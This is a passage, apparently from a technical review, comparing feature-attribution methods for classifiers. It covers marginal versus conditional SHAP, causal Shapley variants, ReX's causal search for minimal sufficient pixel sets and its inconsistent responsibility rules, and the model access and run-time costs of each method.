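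The two rules agree if the features are independent, but features seldom are. Take again the program of Janzing and colleagues, which returns the first of two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that always agree and are 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), the value functions are:

| Known features | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 1/2 |
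| both | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional rule, whichever feature comes first raises the value by 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/4 when averaged over the two orders. Under the marginal rule, $x_1$ adds 1/2 and $x_2$ adds nothing in either order, so $x_1$ gets 1/2 and $x_2$ gets 0. Both sets of scores add up to 1/2, the difference between the output and the average output.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional rule, but they approximate it with the marginal rule because the conditional rule is hard to compute. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, points out this mismatch. Researchers have since disagreed about whether to correct the software or the definition.

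### Marginal SHAP as an intervention on the model

Janzing and colleagues want to correct the definition. Setting some of a program's inputs by hand breaks their link with the remaining inputs, which go on varying together as they usually do. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks an intervention,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

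The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The equation concerns only the program, so it holds regardless of the causal relationships in the world. Janzing and colleagues therefore regard the marginal rule as the right one, and warn other researchers against trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional rule more accurately.

$x_2$ gets 1/4, half the credit, even though the program ignores it. This is consistent with the Shapley axioms. The axiom that gives zero to a feature that adds nothing applies to the value function, not the model, and under the conditional rule, learning $x_2$ alone raises the value from 1/2 to 1.

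The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they included body mass index among the features to explain, conditional SHAP gave it credit even though it was not an input to the model.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, objects that the conditional rule treats correlation as causation. In the two-input example, each input's score of 1/4 is the average of its scores in two cases, one where $x_1$ produces $x_2$ and one where $x_2$ produces $x_1$. In each case, the input that produces the other gets 1/2 and the other gets 0. This criticism is right if we read the scores as causes. Defenders of the conditional rule usually read them as how much each feature helps someone guess the output,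 and on that reading $x_2$ deserves as much credit as $x_1$.

The difference would matter for the pneumonia network. Suppose it ignores the metal token and identifies the hospital from other parts of the X-ray. Marginal SHAP would give the token no credit. Conditional SHAP would give it some, because the token reveals the hospital and so changes the expected output. An engineer deciding whether to cover the token needs the marginal result, since covering it would not change the network's output.

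### The case for realistic inputs

Marginal SHAP gets its causal meaning by running the model on combinations of input values that may never occur. In census data, it can combine "never married" with "husband". Rozenfeld mentions drivers' licences held by children under 16. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show handwritten digits spliced together from different images, which a network was not trained to handle. They argue that the network's behaviour on such inputs is uncontrolled and tells us little about its decisions on real ones.

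They also show that marginal SHAP can hide a bias. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. Its predictions stayed the same for 98.5% of the data and the conditional scores hardly changed, but the marginal score for sex fell to zero. The zero correctly reflects that changing the entry for sex no longer affects the output. But the network still treats men and women much as before, presumably because entries such as "husband" reveal a person's sex.

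In another experiment, Frye and colleagues made 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features each, so they knew in advance which features made a point an outlier. In a normal point all the features agree, apart from noise, while in the 1% that are outliers the first five contradict the rest. A detector found every outlier. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features got the five highest scores. Marginal SHAP was wrong for a quarter of the outliers with very little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level, whereas conditional SHAP made far fewer errors.

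The cause was the splicing, which turned normal points into outliers. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know why a point is unusual. It is weaker evidence that marginal SHAP misdescribes the detector, because the detector does treat spliced points as outliers. Frye and colleagues defined the right answer by how they had made the data, rather than by how the detector works.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional scores should depend on the purpose. They call marginal scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data". They illustrate the use of marginal scores with a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. In a simulation, they changed applicants' features to the average one at a time, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking used marginal scores than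 when it used conditional scores.

That test could hardly have come out otherwise. For a linear model, the marginal SHAP value of a feature is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its average. This is exactly how much the model's score changes when the feature moves to its average. The experiment confirms what marginal SHAP measures, but it can't show that applicants should want to know it.

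For the other purpose, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They identified more of the 40 genes with conditional scores than with marginal ones. The model was sparse, so it tended to use only one gene from each correlated group, and the conditional rule gave some credit to the unused genes. They also tried a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, and then marginal scores spread the credit as well. A biologist can therefore get much of the benefit by using marginal scores with that kind of model. Chen and colleagues think that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI.

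### Causes in the world

Neither rule shows what would happen if someone changed the real feature and that change affected the other features. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) gives the example of a model that receives the season and the temperature but uses only the temperature to predict bicycle rentals. Marginal SHAP gives the season no credit, even though the season affects the temperature. It also gives a 13°C day the same explanation in autumn and winter, although 13°C is unusually warm for winter.

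Causal Shapley values measure the effect of intervening on the real features, so that changing the season also changes the temperature. Marginal SHAP captures only a feature's direct effect on the prediction, while causal Shapley values also include its indirect effects through other features. Computing them requires knowing which features affect which.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) keeps the conditional rule but averages only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. This drops the symmetry axiom, which requires equal scores for features that contribute equally to every set. The other axioms still hold, but they no longer determine unique scores, because the result depends on how the user weights the orders.

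Applied to the program that returns $x_1$, with the input (1, 1), the methods give these scores:

| Method | What happens in the world | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | makes no difference | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | makes no difference | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Causal | $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 1/2 | 0 |
| Causal | a third factor causes both | 1/2 | 0 |
| Causal | $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 1/4 | 1/4 |
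| Asymmetric | $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 1/2 | 0 |
| Asymmetric | $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 0 | 1/2 |

Every row uses the same program and data. In the last row, all the credit goes to an input that the program never uses, because in the real world that input causes the one it does use. Users may want this. In the census data, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it came before marital status and occupation in the assumed causal order.

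Asymmetric values can also change for no good reason. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. If we place the first input before the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, even when the first has no effect on the second.

This difficulty mostly doesn't arise for image classifiers, because pixels don't cause one another. The scene in front of the camera determines all of them, as in the row where a third factor causes both inputs. Causal and marginal values are the same in that case, so the remaining choice for pixels is between marginal and conditional SHAP.

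The do-Shapley values in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) go further and divide up the effect that interventions on the features have on the real outcome, rather than on the model's output. If the outcome is whether a patient has pneumonia, every pixel of the X-ray would get zero, because editing the image doesn't affect the patient. If the outcome is instead the label a radiologist gives after looking at the X-ray, the pixels do cause it. Cheng and colleagues suggest reading image classification in this second way.

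Martin and Haufe give an example of how easily the two kinds of question get mixed up. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Diabetes and carbohydrates both raise the glucose reading, so if the reading is high, learning that the patient ate a big breakfast makes diabetes seem less likely. Conditional Shapley values for the diabetes risk therefore give large breakfasts a negative score, as though they protected against the disease. The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues do the same.

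Martin and Haufe consider this misleading and propose a variant, cc-Shapley, that gives breakfast no importance. It intervenes on the other features while only observing the one it scores. But the negative score describes the model correctly, because a good model would lower its estimate if the breakfast figure rose and the glucose reading stayed the same.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still don't agree on whether the marginal or the conditional rule is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most common software packages use the marginal rule. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, describes the conditional rule as standard. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP,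 a fast version for models built from decision trees, use the marginal rule by default. The conditional rule remains hard to estimate because it requires a separate distribution for every set of known features.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) renews the old objection to the marginal rule, pointing out that the value function can be undefined when the average includes structurally impossible combinations of features.

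In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) accept the argument of Janzing and colleagues but stress how little it covers. The argument assumes a flat causal graph, in which no feature affects any other. This describes a program's inputs but usually not the world that produced the data. In one test, they added a column to a set of marketing records that leaked whether the customer had visited the shop's website. SHAP gave this column a score of 3.67, while the next highest score was 0.13. Changing the column could not have affected anybody's visit, but as an account of the model, the high score is what an engineer needs to find the leak.

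Flaxman and colleagues also report that the choice between SHAP variants made little difference. They compared KernelSHAP and two forms of TreeSHAP. All three tracked the true causal effects about equally well, with correlations within 0.09 of one another, and all three gave substantial credit to a leaked outcome. But none of them fully follows the conditional rule, and Frye and colleagues found in 2020 that TreeSHAP's scores roughly match those from the marginal rule. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that the marginal and conditional rules agree.

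*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, tested eight versions of Shapley values that differed only in what replaced the missing features. It collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. No version made the reviewers' decisions more accurate than having no explanation, but the explanations made them more confident. The cases were tables of financial and medical data, so the result may not carry over to images. Still, it suggests that settling the theoretical dispute would not be enough to make SHAP useful to the people who rely on it.

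Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers report the value function and reference they used along with the scores. This would be an improvement for images, because a reader who sees only "SHAP values" can't know whether a grey patch, a piece of another photograph or a generated completion replaced each masked superpixel.

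## How does ReX find a small set of pixels that is enough for the decision?

ReX looks for a small part of the image that gets the same label as the whole image when everything else is masked, rather than dividing the classifier's score among the pixels. Chockler and colleagues base the search on actual causality, a theory by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl about which events caused a particular outcome.

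A causal model in this theory is a list of variables, each with a rule that determines its value. An intervention overrides one of these rules. A group of events is an actual cause of an outcome if the events and the outcome all happened, changing the events would have prevented the outcome, and changing only some of them would not. When checking these conditions, we may hold other variables at their actual values, which matters when one event influences another. In the forest fire example, where either the lightning or the match would have been enough, the two together are an actual cause, and each is part of a cause.

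### One switch for each pixel

ReX uses a separate causal model for each image $x$ and classifier $N$. Every pixel has a variable $v_i$, which is 1 if the pixel keeps its original value and 0 if it has the baseline value. The model has one output:

$$O(v) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N(x_v) = N(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x_v$ is the image after masking every pixel whose variable is 0. The output depends only on whether the label stays the same, so if masking lowers the classifier's confidence from 99% to 20%, the output is still 1 as long as no other class scores higher.

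Chockler and colleagues define an explanation as a minimal sufficient set of pixels. Turning on only the pixels in the set gives an output of 1, and no smaller subset of them does the same. For the three-patch bus classifier, the two explanations are patch A alone and patches B and C together.

They prove that these sets are exactly the actual causes of the fully masked image not getting the label "bus". The masking of A is one actual cause, because revealing A would restore the label. The masking of B and C together is another. In the original image, where everything is visible, the actual causes of the label "bus" are the smallest necessary sets, A with B and A with C. For the original image, a ReX explanation therefore describes what would have been enough for the label, which may differ from what the label depended on.

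The proof also assumes that the fully masked image gets a different label from the original. If both get the same label, the empty set of pixels is already sufficient. A tumour detector may well label a blank scan "no tumour", and then ReX's definition cannot explain why a healthy scan got that label. The *Background information* page of ReX's documentation lists a separate paper on explaining negative tumour diagnoses, whose method uses ReX as one component.

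### Do pixels cause one another?

The model has no arrows between pixels, which amounts to assuming that setting some pixels doesn't change the others. Without this assumption, something can be sufficient for an outcome without being part of a cause of it. Chockler and Halpern give an example that amounts to a light that is on if either of two switches is on, where the second switch copies the first. Forcing the second switch on is enough to turn on the light, but that switch is not part of any actual cause, because turning off the first switch also turns off the second switch and the light. They prove that this cannot happen when the variables are causally independent.

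Pixels in a photograph are correlated. A red pixel on the side of a bus, for example, usually has red neighbours. Chockler and colleagues argue that pixels can still be treated as independent, because masking some of them breaks the correlations in the data without changing the values of those left visible. They consider independence an accurate description of images, not just a convenient approximation. They make an exception for models said to learn causes, such as concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people have named and then use these to work out the label. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, add that the assumption may not hold for tables and spectra.

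The defence is sound, and is essentially Janzing and colleagues' argument for marginal SHAP, but it doesn't address how sensibly the classifier behaves on a mostly blank picture. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which uses ReX to compare classifiers, acknowledges that almost every masked copy is an out-of-distribution input.

### Responsibility

An image can have a great many minimal sufficient sets, so ReX needs some way to decide which pixels to try first. It uses responsibility, which is higher for a pixel that needs less help from others. If $E_i$ is the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains pixel $i$, then

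$$r_i = \frac{1}{|E_i|}$$

and a pixel that belongs to no such set has a responsibility of zero. In the bus example, A has a responsibility of 1 because it is enough alone. B and C have 1/2 each because each needs the other. SHAP gave the same patches 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which add up to 1. Responsibilities need not add up to anything in particular, and here they add up to 2.

### Why ReX cannot simply compute the answer

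One run of the classifier shows whether a set of pixels is sufficient. Showing that the set is minimal is much harder, because it means ruling out every smaller subset, and a set of 140 pixels has about $10^{42}$ subsets. Removing one pixel at a time is not enough to show this, because a classifier could change its decision when any single pixel is removed and still give the original decision when ten are removed.

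Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of pixels is an explanation is co-NP-complete. In a co-NP problem, a "no" answer is easy to check given the right evidence. Here, a smaller subset that keeps the label is enough to show that a set is not minimal. No short proof is known that works for every "yes" answer. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any other in co-NP, so an efficient general method would settle the open question of whether P equals NP.

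The proof turns a known co-NP-complete problem, checking whether a logical formula can never be true, into a question about pixels. Each variable in the formula is matched with a pixel, which is on when the variable is true and off when it is false. An artificial classifier then outputs 1 if either the formula is true or all the pixels are on, but not both. If the formula can never be true, only the complete image gives an output of 1, so the complete image is a minimal sufficient set. If the formula can be true, either a smaller set of pixels also gives 1 or the complete image gives 0, so the complete image is not a minimal sufficient set. A fast test for minimality would therefore also be a fast test for formulas that can never be true.

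This result is about the worst case, and real classifiers could be easier than the artificial one. But computing exact responsibilities is also intractable in general, so ReX estimates them.

### The search, step by step

ReX first cuts the image at random into four rectangular superpixels. There are 15 ways to leave at least one of them visible. One is the complete image, whose label is already known, so ReX runs the classifier on the other 14. Chockler and colleagues call these masked copies mutants, and a mutant passes if the classifier gives it the original label.

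ReX uses the results to assign responsibility to the superpixels. A superpixel that passes alone gets 1, and if two superpixels pass only together, each gets 1/2. ReX then cuts each superpixel in a passing combination into four pieces and tests those in the same way. If the label needs two superpixels, ReX keeps one fully visible while it divides the other, and then swaps them, because every copy would fail if either were fully masked. The visible superpixel gets no extra responsibility while the other is being divided. The released code appears to work this way, since ReX's *mutant*, the module that makes the masked copies, keeps separate records of "static" and "active" regions.

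By default, ReX continues with only the passing combination that shows the smallest area of the image at each step, because following up every one would take too long. It stops dividing when a superpixel has fewer than 10 pixels, when all four pieces have the same responsibility, or when it reaches a work limit set by the user.

If the important object is in the middle of the image and the first cuts pass through it, all four superpixels may look equally important, which doesn't help locate the important pixels. ReX therefore starts again from a new random partition, 20 times by default. It spreads each superpixel's responsibility evenly over the pixels inside and averages the results over the partitions. A superpixel of 1,000 pixels with a responsibility of 1 contributes 0.001 to each pixel, while one of 10 pixels with the same responsibility contributes 0.1. The next step uses only the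 order of the values on the resulting map, which are not the responsibilities in the definition.

Chockler and colleagues show how the map changes for the photograph of a bus with a person in front of it. After one partition, the map is crude. With more partitions, it develops a peak on each side of the person. After 100, the peak at the rear tyre is clearly stronger, and the other has faded but is still there.

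Finally, ReX starts from a fully masked image and reveals pixels in order of their scores, highest first, until the classifier outputs the original label. The pixels visible at that point are the explanation.

The ReX tutorial demonstrates the whole process on a photograph of a ladybird, which ResNet50 labels with 48% confidence. With 10 partitions, ReX tested 1,106 masked copies, of which 343 passed. The explanation it extracted has 140 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or 0.28%. The tutorial masks pixels with a baseline value of zero, which is close to mid-grey rather than black because the program first rescales the colours so that zero stands for an average colour. On another scale, zero would have stood for a different colour, and ReX might have found a different set of pixels.

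Chockler and colleagues prove that the number of times ReX runs the classifier is at most proportional to

$$2^s\, n\, N$$

where $s$ is the number of superpixels in each partition, $n$ is the number of pixels and $N$ is the number of starting partitions. With $s = 4$, $N = 10$ and the ladybird's 50,176 pixels, the expression comes to about 8 million, so the tutorial's 1,106 copies were far below the worst case. The more important point is that the bound grows in proportion to the size of the image, whereas the number of possible pixel sets doubles with every extra pixel.

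### What "approximately minimal" leaves open

ReX guarantees that its set is sufficient, because it stops only when the classifier has returned the original label for exactly that set. The set may not be minimal, so *3D ReX* (2025), which adapts the method to three-dimensional brain scans, calls its sets "approximately minimal".

One reason is that ReX assumes, as a rule of thumb, that the most responsible pixels are inside the most responsible superpixels, and it ignores the other superpixels. Chockler and colleagues concede that this could miss an important pixel surrounded by unimportant ones, but say they do not encounter this in practice because images are continuous. That is plausible when a classifier relies on a tyre, which covers a whole area, but less certain when it relies on a few scattered pixels. If the search missed such pixels, its output would not show it.

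The last step can also add unnecessary pixels, even if the scores are perfect. Suppose a classifier needs either patches A and B or patches C and D. All four have a responsibility of 1/2, so their order is arbitrary. If ReX reveals A, then C, then B, the label returns at the third patch, and the explanation includes C even though A and B are enough. The scores reflect how much each patch depends on others, but not which ones. Unnecessary pixels are especially likely in images with several separate explanations, such as the bus with two tyres.

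Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019) introduced this last step in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* and acknowledged the redundancy. They expect it to be small because high-ranked pixels have more effect on the decision. They also suggest that it might not be a disadvantage, since studies have found that people prefer explanations with some redundancy. This second argument is about plausibility, and the extra pixels still make the explanation less useful to an engineer who wants to know which pixels the classifier needs.

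Chockler and colleagues describe their sets as very close to minimal on real images, noting that the average explanation covers only 3% to 5% of the image. Their results match this range for two of the three classifiers they tested, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt. For the third, a vision transformer, the averages on four collections of images were between 14% and 22%. Size is also an indirect measure of minimality, since a set that covers 20% of an image could be minimal even if one that covers 3% is three times as large as it needs to be. Measuring how far a set is from minimal would require exact minimal sets, which nobody can compute for images of this size. A check that needs less computation would be to mask each pixel of the final set in turn and see whether the label stays the same. For the ladybird, this would take at least 140 more runs. It would remove some redundant pixels, but it would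 not prove that the remaining set was minimal.

### Two rules with the same name

The June 2026 paper gives two inconsistent rules for responsibility. Its definition counts the pixels that must be *visible* together to keep the label. Its Algorithm 1, which is meant to calculate responsibility for superpixels, counts how many other superpixels must be *masked* before the label depends on the one being scored. If that number is $k$, the responsibility is $1/(k+1)$.

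In the bus example, masking A alone changes nothing. Once B is masked, masking A removes the label, so $k = 1$ and A gets 1/2. Once A is masked, masking either B or C removes the label, so they each get 1/2 as well. The algorithm gives all three patches the same score, although the definition gives A twice as much as the others.

| What the classifier needs | Definition (visible patches) | Algorithm 1 (masked patches) |
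|---|---|---|
| either of two patches | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| both of two patches | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| A, or B with C | A: 1, B and C: 1/2 | 1/2 each |

The first two rows show that the rules are opposites. The definition scores a patch higher if it needs few other patches to keep the label, while the algorithm scores it higher if few other patches must be removed with it to lose the label. The definition better suits a tool that looks for sufficient sets. If ReX ranked the bus patches by the algorithm's equal scores, their order would be arbitrary. Of the six possible orders, two would lead to A, two to B with C, and two to a set with an unnecessary patch, such as A with B.

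The printed pseudocode has a second problem. The accompanying text requires that masking the superpixel change the label, but the line that calculates responsibility omits this condition. Read literally, that line would assign as much responsibility to a patch the classifier ignores as to the others.

The released tool probably follows the definition rather than the rule in Algorithm 1. In ReX's *resp_maps*, the module that stores the scores, the function that calculates responsibility takes a single masked image, and ReX updates its maps from the images that pass. One passing image is enough to count the visible superpixels, but the rule in Algorithm 1 would need two images to compare, one that keeps the label and one that loses it when a further superpixel is masked. The paper also supports this reading with an example in which two superpixels are both necessary for the label, and Chockler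 and colleagues give each a responsibility of 0.5, as in the second row of the table. This evidence is less conclusive than the formula in the source code would be.

Other software may behave differently. In *Add the ReX algorithm to Captum*, stav-af proposes a version of ReX for Captum, a widely used library of explanation methods, and its pseudocode uses $1/(k+1)$. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues use the same rule for B-ReX, a version for logical formulas. They also give a fast exact method for formulas where each variable occurs only once. The bus classifier, "A or (B and C)", is such a formula, and their method gives 1/2 to all three patches. Two programs described as computing "causal responsibility" can therefore rank the same pixels differently even if neither has a bug.

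### From debugging to causes

ReX grew out of DeepCover, a tool that Sun and colleagues presented at a conference in 2020. Like ReX, DeepCover defined an explanation as a minimal sufficient set and revealed pixels in ranked order until the label returned. It adapted its ranking method from software testing. To find a bug, programmers can run many tests and note which lines of the program run more often in the tests that fail. DeepCover treats pixels like lines of code. It makes 2,000 randomly masked copies of the image and counts how often each pixel is visible in copies that keep the label and in copies that lose it.

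For the bus classifier, A is visible in four of the eight possible copies, and all four keep the label. B is also visible in four, but only three of those keep it, so counting ranks A first. The counts depend on which masks are used, so DeepCover adjusts the share of masked pixels, masking more after a copy keeps the label and fewer after a copy loses it.

Chockler, Kroening and Sun replaced the counts with actual causality in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2021). They were interested in partly hidden objects, where the pixels that matter may lie in separate places, and found DeepCover's ranking much less precise on such images. Their paper introduced the division into four superpixels, the repeated refinement and the averaging over random partitions. It also defined responsibility as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ counts masked pixels. The 2026 journal paper changed this definition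 but kept Algorithm 1 from the 2021 paper, which most likely explains the mismatch.

The new definition also changed the complexity class of the problem of finding an explanation. The papers on DeepCover and on hidden objects had both classified the problem as DP-complete, based on a general result about causal models. The proof of that result needs variables that influence one another. Pixels do not influence one another, so the 2026 paper could show that the problem is only co-NP-complete, which is an easier class. This makes little difference in practice, because exact computation on real images is infeasible for both classes.

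Researchers were using ReX for other work by September 2026. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses ReX because, unlike other tools, it provides causal explanations directly. The paper also tests complete explanations, which must be necessary as well as sufficient.

### What else "sufficient" could mean

In ReX, a set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier still gives the same label when all the other pixels are replaced with one particular background. Other methods that look for sufficient sets define sufficiency differently, so their results can differ from ReX's even when every method works perfectly.

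| Method | What fills the rest of the image | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | one baseline | the top class |
| Structured attention graphs | one baseline | most of the confidence |
| Anchors | many random replacements | the top class, nearly always |
| Abductive explanations | every possible value | the top class, always |

Shitole, Li and colleagues, who introduced structured attention graphs in 2021, count a group of patches as sufficient only if it keeps most of the classifier's original confidence, typically 90%. ReX's minimum confidence is zero by default, so the classifier can have very low confidence in the label it gives a ReX set, as *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* notes. With 1,000 classes, a label can come first with a confidence of only a few percent.

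Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) keeps a set of pixels fixed, varies the rest of the input at random, and accepts the set if the label nearly always stays the same. Abductive explanations, which come from formal logic, require the label to stay the same every time. They also require a symbolic description of the model, and Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues point out that the model usually has to be linear or monotonic. ReX doesn't need a symbolic description or a linear or monotonic model. Kelly and Chockler prove that ReX's definition becomes the abductive one if the set has to keep the label in every possible context instead of only the fully masked one.

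The difference matters when some part of the image counts against the label. Suppose a classifier labels an image "bus" whenever patch A is visible, unless patch D is visible and patch B is not. D might be a ladder that suggests a fire engine, and B a route number that rules one out. The complete image gets the label "bus", and so does A alone on a blank background, so ReX would return A. But A and D together do not get the label "bus", so A is not enough if the rest of the image can vary. A method with the stricter standard would return A and B, which would show its user that the route number matters.

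Revealing more pixels can make a classifier drop a label, so it matters whether the other pixels are all masked or only some of them. When Chockler and colleagues revealed pixels in ReX's order on two collections of photographs, ResNet50's confidence over the whole process averaged about 1.2 times its confidence in the complete image. Some of the pixels revealed last must therefore have lowered its confidence in the label.

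Chockler and colleagues considered the stricter standard but rejected it because, they argue, it leads to significantly less intuitive results for images, citing the results of Anchors as evidence. This is an argument from plausibility, so it doesn't establish that sets found against a single baseline are more faithful. Chockler and Halpern describe a standard in between, the partial explanation, which has to keep the outcome only with a stated probability over a chosen range of contexts. For an image, this would mean testing a set against many backgrounds and reporting how often the label stayed the same, which would require more runs of the classifier for every set.

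## What access to the model does each method need, and what does it cost to run?

Grad-CAM needs access to the inside of the network, whereas ReX needs only the label that the classifier gives each image. Chockler and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the user can read any layer of the network. With grey-box access, the user gets the output and some extra information that the owner could withhold, usually the gradient of the output with respect to the input. With black-box access, the user can only send images and read the outputs.

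The table lists what each of seven methods needs to explain one decision. A forward pass is one run of the classifier on one image, and a backward pass computes gradients after such a run.

| Method | Access needed | Forward passes | Backward passes | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | white-box: a layer's feature maps and their gradients | 1 | 1 | layer |
| Integrated gradients | grey-box: gradients for the input | 20 to 300 | 20 to 300 | baseline value, number of steps |
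| GradientSHAP | grey-box: gradients for the input | 5 by default | 5 by default | set of baselines, number of samples, amount of noise |
| KernelSHAP | black-box: class scores | 25 or 500 by default | none | baseline value, superpixels, number of masked copies |
| LIME | black-box: class scores | 5,000 by default | none | baseline value, superpixels, number and weighting of masked copies |
| RISE | black-box: class scores | 4,000 or 8,000 | none | baseline value, number and coarseness of masks, share of the image left visible |
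| ReX | black-box: top class only | 1,106 for the ladybird, plus the final step | none | baseline value, number of partitions, smallest superpixel, search limits |

Grad-CAM's count is fixed, but users can choose the counts for the other methods. Captum's *KernelShap* defaults to 25 masked copies, while Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues' *Rule of Thumb* (2026) gives the usual defaults as 500 for SHAP and 5,000 for LIME. Petsiuk and colleagues' *RISE* (2018) used 4,000 masks for VGG and 8,000 for ResNet50, but even that may be too few. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) tried up to 32,768 masks per image on ResNet50, and the map stabilized for only 389 of 1,000 images.

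Poor default settings can ruin a method's results. Captum's KernelSHAP makes 25 masked copies of the image by default, and treats every number in the image as a separate feature unless the user supplies superpixels. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 numbers, and 25 copies cannot determine that many scores. Chockler and colleagues ran every tool with its default settings, got poor results from KernelSHAP, and suggested that it might not suit images. If they used both of these defaults, a simpler explanation is that 25 copies were far too few.

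SHAP takes up more than one row of the table because its variants need different access. KernelSHAP is black-box, GradientSHAP needs gradients, and DeepSHAP needs the activations inside the network. Even with full access to a model, a user may be unable to run a white-box method on it. DeepSHAP, for example, needs software that can handle every operation in the network, and Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* notes that its version supports only a small set of nonlinear operations. Chockler and colleagues had a similar problem with layer-wise relevance propagation, another method that works backwards through the layers. Captum's version ran on ResNet50 but not on the other two classifiers they tested.

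### Run times

Chockler and colleagues timed the methods on one Nvidia A40, a graphics processor for servers. Grad-CAM was almost instantaneous, and the other gradient methods took about 3 seconds per image. LIME and ReX took about 4 seconds, and RISE about 10. The paper does not report a time for KernelSHAP or separate times for each classifier.

These times cover only making the map. Chockler and colleagues also applied ReX's final step to every method's map to get a small set of pixels that keeps the label. This brought the total to about 6 seconds for ReX and 4 for Grad-CAM, narrowing the gap from 4 seconds to 2. They attribute the narrower gap to Grad-CAM's noisier maps, which make the final step take longer.

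According to ReX's *Configuration* page, ReX reveals ten pixels at a time by default and checks the label after each step. A set of pixels that covers 3% of a 224 by 224 image therefore takes about 150 steps, and one that covers 60% takes about 3,000.

Kelly and Chockler found that Grad-CAM's ranking led to sets of about 2,560 pixels on ResNet50 but 30,460 pixels (61% of the image) on Swin, a vision transformer. A map that takes almost no compute to make can therefore need a long search afterwards, depending on the network.

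ReX's run time also depends on the network. In Kelly and Chockler's study, it took about 6 seconds per image on ResNet50 and the smaller MobileNet, but about 16 seconds on Swin. These times are not directly comparable with those from the A40, because Kelly and Chockler used an Nvidia A100 and computed sets that are necessary as well as sufficient.

A few seconds per image is fast enough for a doctor with one puzzling X-ray, but a developer checking 100,000 images at 6 seconds each would need about a week on one processor. Explanations take much longer on weaker hardware. Without a graphics processor, Rawal and colleagues needed an average of 22 minutes per court case to compute SHAP explanations of a language model's predictions.

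ReX saves time by running the classifier on up to 64 masked copies of the image at once, but this can occasionally change the result. The *Configuration* page warns that a set of pixels can produce the original label in a batch of 64 but not when the classifier runs on that masked copy alone. Rounding error can change the label when its confidence is very low. Users can reduce the problem by setting a minimum confidence, but ReX then needs the classifier's confidence score as well as its top class.

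### What an outside auditor can see

The run times above assume that the classifier is on the user's own machine. *UNBOX* (2026) describes large vision models as increasingly available only through an interface that accepts images and returns outputs, which rules out methods that need weights or gradients. Chockler and colleagues note that networks in healthcare are often proprietary too, so a hospital may have no more access to its classifier's internals than an outside auditor has.

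If the model is accessed through an interface, each masked copy may need a separate request. If each request takes a tenth of a second, the 1,106 copies for the ladybird take nearly 2 minutes, and 8,000 RISE masks take over 13 minutes. The model's owner may also charge for each request.

Access also depends on which outputs the owner chooses to return. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) found that most commercial interfaces return class probabilities but hide the raw scores, which makes the model harder to steal. An auditor therefore can't tell whether "pneumonia" became more likely because its score rose or because the other classes' scores fell.

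If the interface returns only the top class, ReX still works with its default settings. KernelSHAP, LIME and RISE can also work if the auditor scores a kept label as 1 and a lost label as 0, as in the bus example. But each run of the model then provides less information, because masking a patch that cuts the confidence from 99% to 60% without changing the label still scores 1, as if the mask had no effect.

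An auditor who gets probabilities could in principle estimate gradients by changing one number in the image at a time. One gradient for a 224 by 224 colour image would take about 150,000 requests. Integrated gradients uses at least 20 gradients, so it would take at least about 3 million. Rounding in the reported probabilities could still hide the effects of such small changes to the image. Grad-CAM also needs the model's feature maps, which these requests would not reveal.

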